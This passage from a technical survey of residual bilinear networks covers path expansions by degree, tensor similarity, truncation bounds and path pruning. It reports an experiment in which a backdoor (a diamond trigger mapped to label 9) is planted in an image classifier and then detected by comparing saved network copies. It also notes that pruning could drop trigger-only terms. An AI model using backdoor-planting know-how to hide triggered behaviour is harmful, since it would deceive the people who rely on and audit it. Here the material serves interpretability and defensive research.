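where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The left-hand side contains averages of four inputs multiplied together. For Gaussian inputs, such an average is the sum over the three ways to divide the four into pairs, and a pair counts only if its two inputs are the same coordinate. Pairing the inputs of A with each other gives tr(A)tr(B). Each of the other two ways pairs the inputs of A with those of B and gives tr(AB). For example, x_1² and x_2² have no coefficients in common, but their similarity is 1/3 because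 neither is ever negative.

The same formula connects two of the measures of contribution, norm and variance. Subtracting the averages removes the product of traces, so the variance of xᵀAx is 2tr(A²), twice the squared norm of A. Norm and variance therefore rank the terms of a quadratic output in the same order for these Gaussian inputs. This fails at degree 3, because the ratio of variance to squared norm differs between terms. With symmetric coefficients, the ratio is 15 for z_1³ (variance 15, squared norm 1) and 6 for z_1z_2z_3 (variance 1, squared norm 1/6).

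For several layers, the paper starts at the input and computes, at each layer, a matrix of inner products between the hidden coordinates of one network and those of the other. Each step uses only the layer's weights and the matrix from the layer below. This avoids building the enormous tensor of the whole network, but it no longer gives the exact Gaussian average. The published step for bilinear layers includes 2tr(AB) but omits the product of the traces. Adding that product would make the first layer exact but not the later ones, because the outputs of a bilinear layer are not Gaussian.

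The layer-by-layer calculation can also give a low similarity to two deep networks that compute the same function. Suppose one two-layer stack without skip connections computes x_1x_2 and then squares it, while another computes x_1² and x_2² and then multiplies them. Both output x_1²x_2² for every input, so their true similarity is 1. But x_1x_2 has zero inner product with both x_1² and x_2², so the calculation gives a similarity of 0. In a deep stack, a score of 1 still guarantees that the functions are proportional, but a low score does not prove that they differ.

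Biases introduce a smaller error. The paper handles them by appending a constant 1 to the input, but its formula assumes that every coordinate is Gaussian. For a quadratic output with constant term c, applying the formula to the longer input gives 3c² where the correct average has c².

The paper's clearest experiment concerns a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a trigger. The network was a one-layer bilinear classifier of house numbers. During further training, 10% of the images had a small black diamond in one corner and the label 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The paper compared saved copies of the network from before and after the change. The score in the table is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a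 higher score means clearer separation.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detects the backdoor better than the two other measures that don't require knowing the trigger, though its advantage over comparing the weight matrices is modest. The test also needs copies of the model from before the attack, which an auditor may not have.

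In another experiment, a similar classifier was trained on the digits 0 to 4, and the other digits were added one at a time. The digit 9 was then removed from the training data and finally restored. After the removal, the part of the tensor for digit 9 was nearly the same as before 9 was first added. The measure was also applied to a one-layer network trained on addition modulo 113. This network first memorised its training examples and later learned a general rule. The similarity scores showed that it was still reorganising after its accuracy on new examples had become perfect.

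The largest test used 101 saved copies of a two-layer language model with polynomial attention, no MLPs and about 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity showed several distinct phases of training, while other measures distinguished only the earliest copies from the rest. Because the model has two layers, the scores depend on the layer-by-layer calculation. According to the paper, its experiments are better at detecting changes than at identifying the components responsible.

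Real inputs are not Gaussian, so the paper tested tensor similarity on one-layer networks that had to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawn from nine distributions. For eight of these, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the networks' actual outputs was above 0.9. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, it was 0.61, because many weights had no effect on the answer but still affected tensor similarity. These networks had four inputs and computed only quadratics, so the results are weak evidence about deep networks.

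High degrees make the objection stronger, because a Gaussian distribution includes occasional large inputs, and high powers magnify them. For a standard Gaussian input z, the average of z¹⁶ is 2,027,025, so the functions z + z⁸ and −z + z⁸ have a similarity of 0.999999. But if the data never exceeds 0.5 in size, the two functions are almost opposite. At z = 0.5, they equal 0.504 and −0.496.

Sensitivity to inputs outside the data is useful for detecting backdoors, but it is a drawback when deciding which terms matter in ordinary use. One compromise is to use a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix C as the data. For inputs with mean zero, the quadratic formula becomes 2tr(ACBC) + tr(AC)tr(BC). Matching the covariance corrects for inputs that barely vary, such as c in the earlier table, but not for the shape of the distribution. For example, the Gaussian would give a² a variance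 of 2, although a² is constant in the data.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* proposes comparing individual paths through a deep network as future work. Path terms can already be compared by computing each one directly and averaging their products over a real dataset. This avoids the Gaussian assumption but misses any path that is active only on inputs outside the dataset.

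## Which paths carry most of the function

The clearest evidence about degree in a trained bilinear stack comes from a small image classifier, and it suggests that degree-2 terms account for most of the function. The evidence for larger networks is indirect because most of it comes from networks with ordinary nonlinear layers, whose outputs do not split exactly into path terms.

### A classifier that is mostly quadratic

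The house-number classifier from the previous section is a χ-net, which Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues introduced in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. A matrix turns a greyscale photograph into a vector of 256 numbers, three bilinear layers transform this vector, and a final matrix produces a score for each digit. A constant 1 in the input supplies the lower degrees in place of skip connections. During training, normalisation divides by a single average per layer. The researchers later folded these averages into the weights, so the trained network is an exact polynomial of degree up to 8.

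The researchers ranked the network's dimensions with an algorithm called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. It works on the unfolded tree, which contains layer 3 once, layer 2 twice and layer 1 four times, but never builds the tree's enormous coefficient tensor:

1. Orthogonalise, from the input upwards. Flatten each layer's bilinear tensor into a matrix with a row for every output and a column for every pair of inputs. Factor this matrix into RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Keep Q as the new layer and multiply R into both inputs of the next layer. The network's output stays the same, but the last matrix, U, now holds the whole norm.
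2. Diagonalise, from the output downwards. Start with G = UᵀU, which records how strongly the scores depend on each direction entering U. To move below a layer with tensor q, compute G′_jj′ = Σ_oo′k q_ojk G_oo′ q_o′j′k. The eigenvectors of G at each level are the directions to rank, and the eigenvalues are their shares of the squared norm.
3. Truncate. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues at each level, and multiply the projection onto them into the neighbouring layers.

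In the unfolded tree of a three-layer network, the last step discards directions in 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 places. If it discards at most ε²/15 of the squared norm at each place, the relative error of the whole tensor is at most ε.

The usual alternative to ODT is a singular value decomposition (SVD) of each layer separately, which ignores what later layers use. If layer 1 writes 100 coordinates with equal weight and layer 2 reads only one of them, an SVD of layer 1 finds 100 important directions, while ODT finds one. The table shows a similar contrast for the χ-net, using the effective number of dimensions, which is small if a few directions hold most of the norm.

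| Level | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the first matrix | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

According to Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, a value below 2 would mean that the network multiplies other inputs only by the constant direction, which is a linear operation. Layers 1 and 2 come close to this, with products with the constant making up about 90% of the norm of their interaction matrices. Layer 3 is denser and multiplies many different pairs of inputs. This low-dimensional structure also explains why the network stayed accurate after about 70% of the dimensions were removed.

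If the first two layers mostly pass the image through linearly and the third multiplies pairs of the results, most of the network's output comes from terms of degree 2. In the unfolded tree, these terms correspond to paths with the constant on six of the eight leaves and the image on the other two.

The accuracy of networks with different depths supports this reading:

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
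|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree of the χ-net | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| χ-net accuracy | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network accuracy | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23%. Allowing products of two pixels therefore added about 61 percentage points, and three further layers added 2.7. Degree-2 terms seem to account for most of the performance, but this is an inference from these numbers, since Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues did not compute the degree components. The one-layer network is a separate model trained without higher-degree terms, so the quadratic part of the four-layer network might do worse by itself.

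The task may also favour degree 2, because house numbers can be light on dark or dark on light. If pixel values are measured from mid-grey, inverting the contrast flips the sign of a linear score but leaves a quadratic score unchanged. That would explain why the linear model fails and why one multiplication helps so much. The ReLU network gained only 2.3 points from the same increase in depth, so the small benefit of extra layers is not specific to polynomials.

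If the 90% figure refers to the squared norm, the products without the constant still have a third of the norm of those with it. A weight norm also doesn't account for the size of the pixel values, which affects how much each degree contributes.

Small contributions can also determine the model's answer. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues traced the most important directions of layer 3 back to the image through the nearly linear early layers, and obtained recognisable digits and pen strokes. For one picture of a 3 that resembled a 9, the largest single contribution raised the score for 9, but many smaller negative contributions lowered it enough that 3 scored slightly higher.

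Skip connections give a residual stack its linear pass-through, so the stack doesn't have to learn one. The χ-net seems to have learned something similar in its first two layers, which suggests that a residual version would rely heavily on B_3(x, x), the path that enters only the last layer. Nobody has tested this. ODT would also need a lot of memory for a large model, because its memory use grows with the cube of the width. It needs about 17 million numbers at a width of 256 and about 69 billion at 4,096, a common width for language models.

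### Short paths in ordinary residual networks

The idea that a few short paths account for most of a network's function predates this research. Veit and colleagues tested it in 2016 on image classifiers with ReLU layers. Their main network had 110 layers, grouped into 54 modules with a skip connection around each, and classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

In their first experiment, they removed one module at a time from the trained network. Most removals made no noticeable difference, although removing a module that reduced the image's resolution had a modest effect. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance. Removing more modules from the residual network raised the error smoothly, from about 6% with none missing to about 20% with ten missing. With twenty missing, performance dropped severely. Swapping randomly chosen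 modules also raised the error gradually, even though it moved late processing steps ahead of early ones.

Veit and colleagues explained this resilience by counting chains. Deleting a module halves the total number, but short chains are more likely to survive because they use fewer modules. Ten deletions leave only about one chain in a thousand overall. By their formula, 34% of the chains that use five modules survive, compared with 10% of those that use ten and 1.5% of those that use seventeen.

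"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" measured how much gradient passes along paths of different lengths. For each length k, the gradient was sent backwards through k randomly chosen modules and through the skip connections of all the others. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with k. Multiplying the average gradient size for each length by the number of paths of that length showed that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 layers. These make up 0.45% of all paths, since more than 95% pass through 19 to 35 modules.

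As a check, a new network was trained with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch, so that chains averaged 11.5 modules in length. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full model's 6.10%. Long chains therefore seem unnecessary for training this network. The multiplication step is less conclusive, because it adds up the sizes of gradients that may point in different directions and partly cancel.

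In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) tested the same idea by making networks wider instead of deeper. They put several functions side by side in each module and added their outputs. A 14-layer network with ten functions per module had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 6.37% of a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per module did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still useful.

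Placing bilinear layers in parallel keeps the degree low. Three parallel layers compute x + Q_1 + Q_2 + Q_3, where Q_l = B_l(x, x). This expression has four terms and degree 2, while the same layers in sequence give 42 paths and degree 8. Abdi and Nahavandi counted the same number of chains in both designs because they treated using two parallel functions together as a separate path, but adding two outputs creates no term that combines them.

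### Why the chain counts do not carry over

These experiments don't show which polynomial degrees matter in a bilinear stack. Dherin and Munn say that even an ordinary residual network is not exactly an ensemble (a group of separate models that vote), because its paths share weights. In a bilinear stack the paths are also trees, so both experiments would measure something different.

In a three-layer stack, a lesion leaves only 6 of the 42 trees, not half of them, and most of the loss is at high degrees:

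| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths before the lesion | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Paths after the lesion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one layer from a twelve-layer stack leaves 11 of the 12 paths of degree 2, 110 of the 132 of degree 3 and 1,045 of the 1,386 of degree 4, but almost none of the total number of paths. If the stack still worked after losing any one layer, the removed high-degree terms would have to be small, cancel one another or contribute little to the task. Removing a layer would therefore be a stronger test of whether low degrees suffice than it was for Veit and colleagues.

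The gradient experiment would be less informative. A gradient chain that passes through layer 2 and skips layer 1 multiplies a small change v in the input as follows:

2B_2(r_1, v) = 2B_2(x, v) + 2B_2(B_1(x, x), v)

The first part comes from the quadratic term B_2(x, x) and the second from the cubic term 2B_2(x, B_1(x, x)). The chain uses only one layer but includes the effect of a two-layer path, because the gradient depends on everything already in the stream. In a twelve-layer stack, a chain through the last layer alone includes derivatives of terms up to degree 2,049, so most of the gradient could come from short chains even if high-degree terms dominated the output.

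Trees also weaken a theoretical reason to expect high orders to be small. Dherin and Munn cite an analysis of very deep residual networks in which the contribution of order k shrinks like 1/k!. A simple example shows where the factorial comes from and why branching removes it. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each of twelve layers adds either one twelfth of its input, which is linear and gives chains, or one twelfth of its input squared, which is bilinear and gives trees.

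| Layer uses | Linear layers | Bilinear layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

A chain must use its layers in order, so a set of three layers gives only one chain. In a bilinear stack, the same three layers give six trees, because an earlier layer can feed either input of a later one. These extra trees offset the factorial, so with many layers the contributions of successive degrees form a geometric series, x + x² + x³ + …, where x is the starting value. High degrees still fade when x is well below 1, but that is due to the size of the input and the weights rather than how the paths combine.

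### Large terms that cancel

Path terms can also be large because layers partly cancel one another's outputs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. These vectors would be roughly perpendicular if each layer only added new information, and their cosine similarity would be positive if layers reinforced one another. In five of the families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors from adjacent layers often had negative similarity, averaging about −0.2 and falling as low as −0.4. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related. The negative similarity was strongest in the first two thirds of these models and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

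A similarity of −0.2 means only partial cancellation. If two vectors have equal length, the squared length of their sum is 20% smaller than if they were perpendicular. But two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues also found that the pattern was absent early in the training of three models and developed later, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

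Rescaling the first layer's output tested whether the second layer responds to it. Doubling the output made the second layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition. The second layer was then approximated by its matrix of derivatives, which was analyzed along the fifty strongest directions in the first layer's output. In pairs of adjacent layers with opposing outputs, the eigenvalues for these directions clustered around −1 and 0.5. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the second layer removes everything the first layer wrote in that direction, while 0.5 means that it adds half as much again. The cancellation is selective and can be complete in some directions. However, the fifty directions held only slightly more than 15% of the output's variance.

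Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this explanation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found a related pattern by comparing each layer's output with the entire residual stream. There was a sharp shift around the middle of the network, from earlier layers that erased features to later layers that strengthened them.

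A bilinear stack can carry out such a correction by multiplication. Suppose layer 1 adds x_1x_2 to the third coordinate, which starts at zero. Layer 2 then multiplies the third coordinate by the fourth and subtracts the result, which gives

x_1x_2 − x_1x_2x_4 = x_1x_2(1 − x_4)

Layer 2 removes the feature only when the context rules it out, provided x_4 is 1 in those contexts and 0 in all others. When x_4 is 1, the quadratic and cubic terms cancel exactly, even though ranking terms by size could put both near the top.

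In a stack without biases, a correction that depends on the previous layer's output always has a higher degree than the term it corrects, because the later layer multiplies that term by something else in the residual stream. Some large low-degree terms may therefore be candidates that higher-degree terms later remove. The language models that Patrawala and colleagues studied have attention, normalisation and non-polynomial MLPs, and nobody has reported whether the same pattern develops in bilinear models.

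### Small terms that matter

A small part of a layer's output can have a large effect on predictions. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) replaced individual MLPs in small language models with the linear map that best matched their outputs on Wikipedia text. In the first block of llama-160m, this map explained 96% of the output variance, but substituting it for the MLP raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 76 from a baseline of about 41. Adding a small bilinear layer to the map explained only another 0.2 percentage points of variance but reduced the perplexity increase to 43.

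In TinyLlama-1.1B, by contrast, the best linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance in the two MLPs that Whipp tested, but replacing either MLP with a simple layer raised perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1, from 19.8. A few coordinates can also account for most of the total variance. In GPT-2's third MLP, a linear map explained 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% for the median output coordinate, because one coordinate dominated the total.

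Whipp also tested whether quadratic terms could account for what the linear maps missed. Across 36 MLPs in three models, adding a bilinear layer typically explained less than one additional percentage point of variance, and never more than 13. Whipp concluded that the remaining computation is of higher order or spread over many interactions. But the bilinear layer had only 16 hidden units, whereas a GPT-2 MLP has 3,072, and a general quadratic function of 768 inputs has 295,296 different products for each output. The experiment rules out a simple quadratic remainder in most of these MLPs, but not a complicated one. Whipp partly acknowledges this, noting that a higher rank might recover more.

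Yoo (2026) claims more broadly, in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, that a layer's important computation is concentrated in the small part that a simple approximation misses. The evidence is that when Yoo approximated each layer with simple maps that process every token separately, and substituted these into the model, worse approximations changed the predictions more. The average rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91 for four Pythia models, but only 0.32 for DistilGPT2. However, Yoo only removed the part that the approximation misses, and removing more of almost anything would be expected to change the output more. Removing an equally large piece of the main component would have been a fairer comparison.

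### The evidence by degree in language models

Nobody appears to have published how much f_1, f_2 and the higher-degree components contribute to the output or loss of a trained residual bilinear language model. The graded forward pass could measure this with a modest amount of computation if the model has no normalisation. The attention-only results described earlier don't show it, since all their terms have degree 1. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* used trained bilinear transformers, but on synthetic polynomials, so the degree that the task required was known in advance.

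The nearest result for text comes from *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024), which trained networks to fill in missing words in TinyStories. Each layer mixes the positions in the text with fixed weights, and all layers except the last then square the result, with skip connections around them. Squaring is what a bilinear layer does when W and V are equal, so apart from normalisation this is a residual bilinear stack with a linear layer at the end.

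With n layers there are n − 1 squarings, so the scores for the missing word have degree up to 2^(n−1) in the visible words. Rende and colleagues also count the missing word, which gives interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 words. An appendix gives the number of words as n + 1, but multiplying out the layers supports the larger figure. Their networks with two, four and six layers had maximum degrees of 2, 8 and 32, or interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 words. The final loss fell each time the maximum rose.

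This suggests that degree 2 is not enough even for simple stories, unlike for the house numbers. The comparison doesn't isolate degree, because the deeper networks also had more parameters. They also used LayerNorm, so none of them was exactly a polynomial of the stated degree. Since each network was trained separately, the results don't show how any one network's output is divided among degrees.

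Rende and colleagues then used these networks to rewrite passages from the stories, producing three versions that limit interactions to 3, 9 or 33 words. They measured an ordinary four-layer transformer's loss on each version while it trained on the original stories. The loss stopped improving after about 10,000 steps on the 3-word version and about 30,000 on the 9-word version, but was still falling at 100,000 steps on the 33-word version. A small GPT-style model showed the same order. The versions from deeper networks may also resemble real text more closely in other ways, but the results suggest that the models learn low-order interactions first and continue to benefit from higher-order ones.

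An experiment by Rende and colleagues shows why a residual stack might learn in this order. They trained a three-layer network on artificial data containing interactions among four words. The loss first levelled off at the best value possible with two-word interactions, and then at the best value possible with three-word interactions. The last layer's weights changed first, then the second layer's, then the first layer's. Skip connections let the last layer use the input directly from the start of training. The first layer's output is squared and then multiplied by later weights, so the first layer's gradient is close to zero when all the weights are small. The same reasoning applies to paths with many layer uses in a bilinear stack, since each use multiplies the term by another set of small weights. Low-degree terms therefore have an advantage early in training, but the results on TinyStories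 suggest that it does not last.

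## Truncating by degree and pruning by path

Truncation drops every term of the expansion above a chosen degree. Its error has an upper bound that depends only on the weights and the length of the input. Pruning drops terms that appear unimportant when measured, whatever their degree, but several features of the expansion can distort those measurements.

### A bound on the truncation error

Write |x| for the length of a vector x, and let β be a number such that every layer satisfies

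|B_l(u, v)| ≤ β |u| |v|

for all u and v. To find such a number from the weights, take the most that each of P, W and V can lengthen a vector of length 1, multiply the three values together, and use the largest result over all layers.

A path of degree k uses layers k − 1 times, and each use contributes at most a factor of β, so the length of its term is at most β^(k−1)|x|^k. In the notation that lists a path's layer numbers in a row, each path of degree k is a different string of k − 1 numbers. Only L^(k−1) such strings exist, so

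|f_k(x)| ≤ β^(k−1) L^(k−1) |x|^k

With ρ = βL|x|, the right-hand side becomes |x|ρ^(k−1). If ρ is below 1, these limits form a shrinking geometric series, and all the components above degree K together have a length of at most

|x| ρ^K / (1 − ρ)

A value of ρ below 1 guarantees that no layer, applied directly to x, adds a vector longer than 1/L of x itself.

The simplest case is a stream that holds a single number r, to which every layer adds βr². For three layers and x = 1, the path counts give the output as

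1 + 3β + 6β² + 9β³ + 10β⁴ + 8β⁵ + 4β⁶ + β⁷

At β = 0.1 the output is 1.3701, and degrees 1 and 2 supply 1.3 of it.

| Highest degree kept | Sum of kept terms | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3701 | 0.4286 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.0701 | 0.1286 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.0101 | 0.0386 |
| 4 | 1.369 | 0.0011 | 0.0116 |

At β = 1 the output is 42, and degrees 1 and 2 contribute only 4. The bound does not apply here, because ρ is 3.

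Even when it applies, the bound is often loose. It includes strings that are not valid paths. At degree 4, for example, it includes 27 strings, but a three-layer stack has only 9 paths. It uses the strongest layer's β for every layer and adds up the lengths of terms that may partly cancel. It is also calculated as if every vector pointed in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. If a layer squares the input's component along one fixed direction, the average output for a randomly oriented input with 512 coordinates is 1/512 of the largest possible output for an input of that length.

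A tighter version replaces each layer by a single number β_l and runs

s_l = s_(l−1) + β_l s_(l−1)², starting from s_0 = |x|

while keeping the degrees separate, as in a graded forward pass. The part of degree k in s_L is a limit on |f_k(x)|. This limit holds for any ρ, because the sum is finite. In the earlier two-layer example, layer 1 adds ab to the second coordinate and has β_1 = 0.5, while layer 2 adds the square of the second coordinate to the first and has β_2 = 1. At (0.2, 0.3), the terms above degree 2 add up to 0.0396. The simple bound gives 0.67, and the tighter one gives 0.051.

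Truncation can still fail on larger inputs, because multiplying x by c multiplies the degree-k component by c^k. In the single-number example with β = 0.1, dropping everything above degree 2 causes an error of 5% at x = 1. At x = 10, the output is 420 but the kept terms sum to 40, so the error is 90%. Any truncation that drops a component that isn't zero everywhere will be inaccurate for some large enough inputs.

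A task may also require a higher degree, as the cubic function did for the restricted transformers in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*.

### Scaling the layers to control high degrees

Multiplying every layer's output by a factor λ below 1 shrinks the high-degree terms most. The series in λ given earlier for general residual layers F_1 to F_n is the Residual Expansion Theorem of Dherin and Munn. Their full version also includes an encoder before the residual layers and a decoder after them. The proof adds one layer at a time, extending the formula from n − 1 layers to n. The last layer adds λF_n evaluated at the output of the first n − 1 layers. Expanding this in a Taylor series around the encoded input gives λF_n plus λ² times the sum of F_n′ applied to each earlier F_i. These are the terms up to λ² needed to complete the formula for n layers.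 The proof does not write out the higher powers.

For a bilinear stack without biases, the whole series follows from a change of variable. The scaled network computes r_l = r_(l−1) + λB_l(r_(l−1), r_(l−1)). Multiplying both sides by λ and writing s_l = λr_l gives

s_l = s_(l−1) + B_l(s_(l−1), s_(l−1)), with s_0 = λx

This is the original network with input λx, so the scaled network's output is

f(λx)/λ = f_1(x) + λ f_2(x) + λ² f_3(x) + … + λ^(2^L − 1) f_(2^L)(x)

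The expansion in λ is therefore the expansion by degree, and for three layers it ends at λ⁷.

Scaling also changes the truncation bound, because ρ becomes λβL|x|. With λ = 1/L, ρ equals β|x| and no longer depends on depth. With λ = 1/√L, ρ still grows as √L.

Dherin and Munn tested both scalings on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Veit and colleagues used. Each layer had two convolutions with a ReLU between them. The table shows the test accuracy at the best of ten learning rates, averaged over five runs.

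| Scaling of each layer | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, with batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| λ = 1, no normalisation | 85.2% | failed | failed |
| λ = 1/n, no normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| λ = 1/√n, no normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The 1,000-layer networks have half as many channels because memory was limited, so part of the drop in the last column may be due to their smaller width.

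They suggest that 1/n suppresses the higher orders too much. About n^k/k! terms have k layer uses. If these terms are of similar size, scaling by 1/n leaves a total of about 1/k! for order k, while scaling by 1/√n leaves about n^(k/2)/k!. This estimate assumes that the terms point in the same direction. The sum of n perpendicular terms of equal length is only √n times as long as each term, which would explain why 1/√n was enough to keep training stable.

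In a separate test with 16 layers, accuracy rose with λ up to 1/√16, or 0.25, and training diverged at 0.33 and above. This test used a single learning rate. The 10-layer network in the table trained at λ = 1 after a search over learning rates, so the point of divergence probably also depends on the learning rate.

These experiments support scaling as a substitute for normalisation, but they don't show which orders matter, because Dherin and Munn measured accuracy rather than the sizes of the terms. Their networks also used ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero, so the Taylor series in the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

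### A procedure for pruning paths

Pruning methods for language models usually remove connections between components, such as the connection from one attention head to a later MLP. The components and connections that remain form a circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC that works backwards from the output. For each connection, it replaces the value passed along with the value from a corrupted prompt, which doesn't call for the behaviour under study. It then compares the resulting predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The algorithm leaves the connection out if the divergence rises by less than a threshold, and restores it otherwise.

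One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But its results depended on its settings. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it did poorly with corrupted prompts but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested connections also affected the result.

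The same approach can be adapted to path terms, though this version is untested:

1. Choose the candidates. A twelve-layer stack has 585 terms of degree 4 or less after merging mirror images. The sum of all higher-degree terms can be one further candidate, computed by subtracting the 585 terms from the full output.
2. Remove one candidate by subtracting its value from the network's output.
3. Measure the loss, or the KL divergence from the full network, over a dataset.
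4. Leave the candidate out if the increase is below a threshold, and restore it otherwise. Then test the next one.
5. Refit what remains, by giving each kept term an adjustable multiplier and adding a constant, and measure the loss again on new data.

Subtracting a path term is more selective than cutting a connection. Cutting the connection from layer 1 to layer 2 removes both 2B_2(x, B_1(x, x)) and B_2(B_1(x, x), B_1(x, x)), while subtraction can remove either one alone.

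The refit matters because a removed term's contribution may be simple enough for the remaining terms to reproduce after adjustment. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a removed component with a fitted constant instead of zero, which prevents a term that never varies from looking essential. Fitting multipliers on the remaining terms can recover more. In the earlier example z³ − 3z, removing −3z causes a mean squared error of 9, and multiplying the remaining z³ by 0.4 reduces it to 3.6. However, 0.4z³ isn't a term of the original network, so the loss before refitting better measures what the network's own terms do.

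### How pruning can go wrong

Cancellation can make unnecessary terms look essential. In the earlier example with the terms 10b² and −9b², removing either one raised the loss by at least 243, but removing both raised it by 3. With a threshold of 5, a procedure that tests terms one at a time would keep both.

A researcher can look for terms with large negative covariances and test them as a group, or fit all the multipliers at once with a penalty on their total size. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) does something similar for connections in transformers, choosing a sparse set jointly instead of testing connections one at a time. The problem is easier for path terms because the output is a linear function of their multipliers, so minimising squared error is ordinary linear regression. In the example, a small penalty would drop −9b² and keep 10b² with a multiplier close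 to 0.1. This gives a shorter formula but hides the cancellation between two layers.

Redundancy has the opposite effect and makes important components look unnecessary. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. Normalisation can also hide the effect of removing a component. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), disabling a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. Holding LayerNorm's scale at its original value during the test avoids this amplification.

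In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe redundancy as an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. They distinguish it from an AND gate, which needs both inputs, and from a plain sum. Corrupting connections in a normal run finds all the inputs to an AND gate but misses some or all of the inputs to an OR gate. Restoring normal values in a corrupted run does the reverse. They run both tests and assign connections found only by the first to AND gates, those found only by the second to OR gates, and those found by both to sums.

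For inputs a and b that are 0 or 1, a bilinear stack can compute AND as the product ab and OR as a + b − ab. If both inputs are 1, setting a to 0 everywhere leaves the OR output at 1, so a looks unnecessary. Removing only the term a changes the output to 0, because −ab remains. Removing a term and removing its source can therefore give opposite answers about whether a matters.

B_1 appears in many path terms, so changing or deleting its weights to remove one term affects all the others. Researchers therefore usually have to evaluate a pruned list term by term, rather than run it as a smaller network of the same kind. They can also easily keep more of the network than they intended. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two ways of testing circuits from ACDC. One kept only the selected connections, and the other kept every outgoing connection of any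 component with at least one selected connection. The second raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The equivalent mistake in a bilinear stack would be to select one path through a layer but leave the whole layer running during the test.

Makou and colleagues also found that pruning doesn't identify a unique circuit. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying how common the tokens were. Circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but each worked about as well on the other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their method can detect real differences, since it found separate circuits in small transformers trained to use two different rules. They recommend repeating the extraction, keeping the connections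 that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on the other conditions.

Unusual inputs are harder to account for, because a dataset may contain no examples of them. In the earlier table, the term 100c² hardly affected the loss because c was always close to zero, but at c = 1 it changes the output by 100. Pruning on clean images could likewise discard a term that responds only to a backdoor's trigger. The weights give a bound that doesn't depend on the dataset. A term of degree k has length at most its weight norm times |x|^k, so the sum of these limits over all the removed terms bounds the change in output for any input of a given length. The tensor similarity measure from *When Are Two Networks the Same?* could also compare the original and pruned networks without data, though it has problems with deep stacks.

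### Reading the quadratic part

The degree-2 component is easier to interpret than the higher ones. For a single output, or any weighted combination of outputs, it has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric interaction matrix. In a stack without biases, Q is the sum of the interaction matrices of all the layers, so quadratic terms that cancel between layers do not appear in Q.

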